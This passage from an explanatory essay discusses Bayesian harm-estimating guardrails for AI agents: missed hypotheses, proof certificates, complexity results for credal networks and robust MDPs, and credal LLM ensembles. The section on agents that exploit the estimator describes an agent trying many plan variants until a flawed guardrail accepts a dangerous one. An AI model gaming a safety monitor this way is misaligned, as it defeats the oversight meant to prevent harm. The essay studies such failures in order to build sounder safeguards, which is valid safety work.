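A missing hypothesis is the most dangerous error because the network's own samples don't reveal it. If the network has learned to give hypothesis 3 almost no weight, it almost never samples it, so training doesn't reveal that the hypothesis's prior times likelihood is much higher than that weight implies. The guardrail then accepts the higher dose without signaling any uncertainty. Searching for harm directly may not help. Bengio points out that if the same network produces both the ordinary samples and the samples conditioned on harm, a hypothesis missing from one set will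 be missing from the other.

Bengio's main remedy is a separate, more exploratory sampler, which can draw hypotheses to which the main network assigns low probability. Including published theories, as he also suggests, would help too. The guardrail could also search longer before a difficult decision, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo improves on its network's initial estimates by exploring possible continuations. More computing power should reduce all three kinds of error, but none of these methods shows when the search has gone on long enough.

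### Agents that exploit the estimator

An error that is rare among ordinary proposals may become common once an agent chooses proposals to get past the guardrail. Suppose a dangerous plan has many variants, and the guardrail wrongly accepts each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If these errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail accepts at least one variant is 63% after the agent has tried 10,000 of them and 99% after about 46,000.

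If training rewards the agent for completing tasks, the agent will tend to repeat whatever the guardrail lets through, including high-reward actions that the guardrail should have rejected. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Bengio and colleagues note that neural networks are also vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them.

If the posteriors were exact, the agent would gain nothing from such a search, because the worst-case guarantee would cover every action it could propose. An approximation with a low average error doesn't provide that guarantee. The builder could limit how often the agent may revise a rejected plan, and could train another system to look for mistakes before the agent finds them. These measures make mistakes harder to exploit, but can't show that none remain.

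### Proving that no alarming hypothesis exists

If a search finds no alarming hypothesis, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Bengio would prefer a mathematical certificate that none exists, an approach his collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore. For the worst-case rule, the certificate would have to show that every hypothesis that passes the cutoff puts the probability of harm at or below C.

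Branch and bound can produce such a proof. The program divides the hypotheses into groups and calculates a limit for each group that no member can exceed. It discards a group if the limit is low enough to rule out every member, and divides the remaining groups further. Once it has discarded every group, it has ruled out every hypothesis without checking each one separately.

Finding limits that are tight enough is difficult. No likelihood can exceed 1, so the weight of a hypothesis is at most its prior divided by $Z$. At the water works, $Z$ is 0.2, so the program can discard every hypothesis with a prior below 0.00004, because its weight can't reach 0.0002. But $Z$ shrinks quickly as data accumulate. If the guardrail had 1,000 yes-or-no readings and gave each one a probability of 0.9, $Z$ would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, the program could then discard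 only hypotheses longer than 164 bits. To discard shorter ones, it would need to show that a whole group fits the data badly, for instance because all its members share a false law of chemistry.

### How hard the general problem is

Results on NP-hard problems from two neighboring fields show why a fast method for every case is unlikely. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, though particular cases can still be easy. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

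The first field studies credal networks. A Bayesian network describes a system as variables connected by arrows, with probabilities for each variable that depend on the variables pointing to it. A credal network replaces these probabilities with credal sets. An event's probability is always highest at some combination of extreme points, one from each set, but there can be a huge number of combinations. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with about 69 billion of them.

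Ordinary Bayesian networks are easy to calculate with if they are polytrees, which have no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) proves that with credal sets, the problem is NP-complete even for polytrees. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) shows that it is NP-hard even for simple trees whose variables have at most three values. But if every variable in a polytree has only two values, the 2U algorithm solves it in polynomial time. For networks with loops, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the problem in a class that contains all of NP.

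The other field studies robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. In a robust one, the probabilities can take any values in an uncertainty set, and the aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in the worst case. Without restrictions on the set, even calculating the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a case that is hard even though only one action is possible.

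A policy is easy to check against a short, explicit list of models, because a computer can evaluate it under each model and take the worst result. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a nearly optimal policy for such a list can still be NP-hard. In their example with just two models, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy's is only 0.1. A guardrail has an easier task than a planner because it only has to check what the agent proposes, and its main difficulty is getting the list of models.

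The problem becomes tractable under a condition called rectangularity. In its most common form, the uncertainty set contains a separate range of probabilities for each state and action, and the worst case can use any combination of choices from these ranges. A computer can then find the worst case at each step and combine the results into the overall worst case. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that checking a fixed policy takes polynomial time if linear constraints define the ranges. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how the usual algorithms for finding good policies also carry over.

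A rectangular set makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the works plans to use one chemical on Monday and another on Tuesday. The first has a 0.04 chance of causing harm if the water is acidic, the second has the same chance if it is alkaline, and both are otherwise harmless. If the two hypotheses are that the water is acidic on both days and that it is alkaline on both days, the plan has a 0.04 chance of causing harm under either one, and the guardrail accepts it. A rectangular set also includes acidic water on Monday and alkaline water on Tuesday. The chance of harm is then about 0.078, so the guardrail rejects the plan, even though neither hypothesis allows that combination.

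### Small sets that a computer can handle

A builder could keep the calculation manageable by describing the uncertainty with only a few unknown quantities. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language for this, in which programs can include both ordinary coin flips and flips whose bias is unknown. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program calculates that the probability of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81.

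Each unknown flip has a name, and flips with the same name share a bias. In the example with two chemicals, a program could use one name to make the water equally acidic on both days, which keeps the worst case at 0.04. With a separate name for each day, the worst case would rise to 0.078, as with the rectangular set.

The program computes exact bounds by trying every combination of extreme values. With $k$ unknown flips, this takes $2^k$ passes, or about a billion for 30 flips. Liell-Cock and Staton note that computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. They offer two faster methods. One moves step by step toward worse outcomes, but it can stop before reaching the worst case and so understate how bad it is. The other carries lower and upper limits through the calculation in a single pass. Its range always contains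 the exact one but can be much wider. In one case, it gave an expected score between −5 and 5 when the exact answer was 0.

The single-pass method suits a guardrail as a first check. If its upper limit on harm is at or below C, no distribution in the credal set puts harm above C, so the guardrail can accept the action without further calculation. Only the remaining actions need the exact method.

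### Can a few models represent the plausible set?

Large language models have too many adjustable numbers for such calculations. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead train an ensemble of five adapters, which are small additions to a fixed language model, using different settings and different samples of the training data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that the five adapted models give it. The system commits to an answer only if interval dominance excludes every alternative.

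On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. It committed less often when its evidence was bad. On questions about a text passage, it committed 31–48% of the time with the right passage and 4–8% of the time after the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

Five adapters are still a poor substitute for a plausible set with a low cutoff. If they were five independent draws from the posterior at the water works, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was hypothesis 3. For a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻⁸, the chance would be 1 in 20 million. Adapters aren't really draws from a posterior, but nothing in their training pushes them toward unlikely dangers either. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters cover too few of the plausible alternatives, and that all five can share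 errors from the underlying model. Extra adapters can only widen the range, but in the team's tests the benefit leveled off at four, possibly only because the adapters were too similar.

Agreement between the adapters also doesn't mean that a request is safe. With one underlying model, the system committed on 97% of harmful requests and only 38% of harmless ones, because the adapters agreed to refuse the harmful ones. A guardrail would therefore need its ensemble to estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and couldn't rely on how confidently the models answer.

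An ensemble could be more useful if its members had different jobs, with some trained to predict as much harm as possible from the proposed action while still fitting the data. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a related idea for future work, which is to train adapters to disagree about specific ways conditions might change. At the water works, one member might focus on reactions at untested concentrations and come up with hypothesis 3, which five ordinary models would probably miss. The guardrail would still have to check that hypothesis 3 passes the cutoff, and if the ensemble found nothing alarming, that wouldn't guarantee the action was safe.
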